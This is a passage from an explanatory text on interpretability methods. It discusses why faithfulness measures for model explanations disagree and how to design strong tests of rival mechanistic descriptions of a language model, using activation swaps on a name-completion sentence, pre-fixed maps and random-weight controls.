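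The notice is meant to explain why the lender refused this applicant, so Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing her with someone who only just qualified rather than with an ideal customer. They do not think this purpose also determines how to divide joint effects.

Measures of faithfulness sometimes disagree because some of them are bad. Shanklin and colleagues cite Tomsett and colleagues (2020), who found that measures for highlighted pictures did not all measure the same thing, and other work on the distortions caused by unnatural inputs. In Kumar and Ahuja's comparison of surrogates, one older measure scored a random explanation far above a perfect one. A measure that fails when researchers know the right answer is a poor measure of whatever it was meant to assess. If two measures both pass tests with known answers and still disagree, they probably measure different things.

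All eight measures compare a model's outputs, so they cannot settle the dispute between people who want a description of the model's behaviour and people who want a description of the steps in its computation. Shanklin and colleagues treat this dispute as a disagreement about what faithfulness means, which choosing different comparisons or averages will not resolve.

### What a strong test would include

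A strong test uses inputs or swaps for which rival descriptions predict different behaviour. Suppose a researcher thinks a language model completes the sentence about Juana and Kristi by tracking the order of the names. A rival description is that the model picks the name that occurs only once. Both descriptions predict "Juana", and they agree on every ordinary sentence of this form, so the model's accuracy cannot show which one is right.

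A researcher can do this with a swap. She takes a second sentence, "Tom and Ann found a book. Tom gave it to", which should end in "Ann", and copies the relevant part of the model's state from this sentence into its run on the first.

| What the copied part holds | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| whether the first or the second person is giving | Kristi |
| the name that has occurred only once | Ann |
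| nothing that the model uses | Juana |

To copy the relevant part, she needs a map. She should choose the kind of map in advance, train it on one set of sentences, and then leave it unchanged while she tests sentences with new names and different wording. Otherwise the map could learn whatever answers her favoured description predicts. She should also decide beforehand which comparisons to make, what counts as success and how to combine the results, since a different choice might reverse the ranking of the two descriptions.

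Finally, she should repeat the whole procedure, including training the map, on a copy of the model with random weights. If the trained model scores 95% and the untrained copy 93%, the result is almost no evidence of what the model learned. If the copy scores near chance, the map alone probably did not produce the trained model's score. A trained model that cannot do the task is a useful second control, as with the two smallest Pythia models.

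A test that gives a high score on an untrained network cannot support a claim about what training produced. The description being tested may still be true, as Heap and colleagues' single-word features showed.

A failed test doesn't prove a description false either. A linear map fixed in advance will miss a concept that the network stores nonlinearly, and Csordás and colleagues' small recurrent networks stored concepts that way. A researcher who then tries a more flexible map needs new test sentences and a new control on an untrained network, because the flexible map may succeed on that network too.
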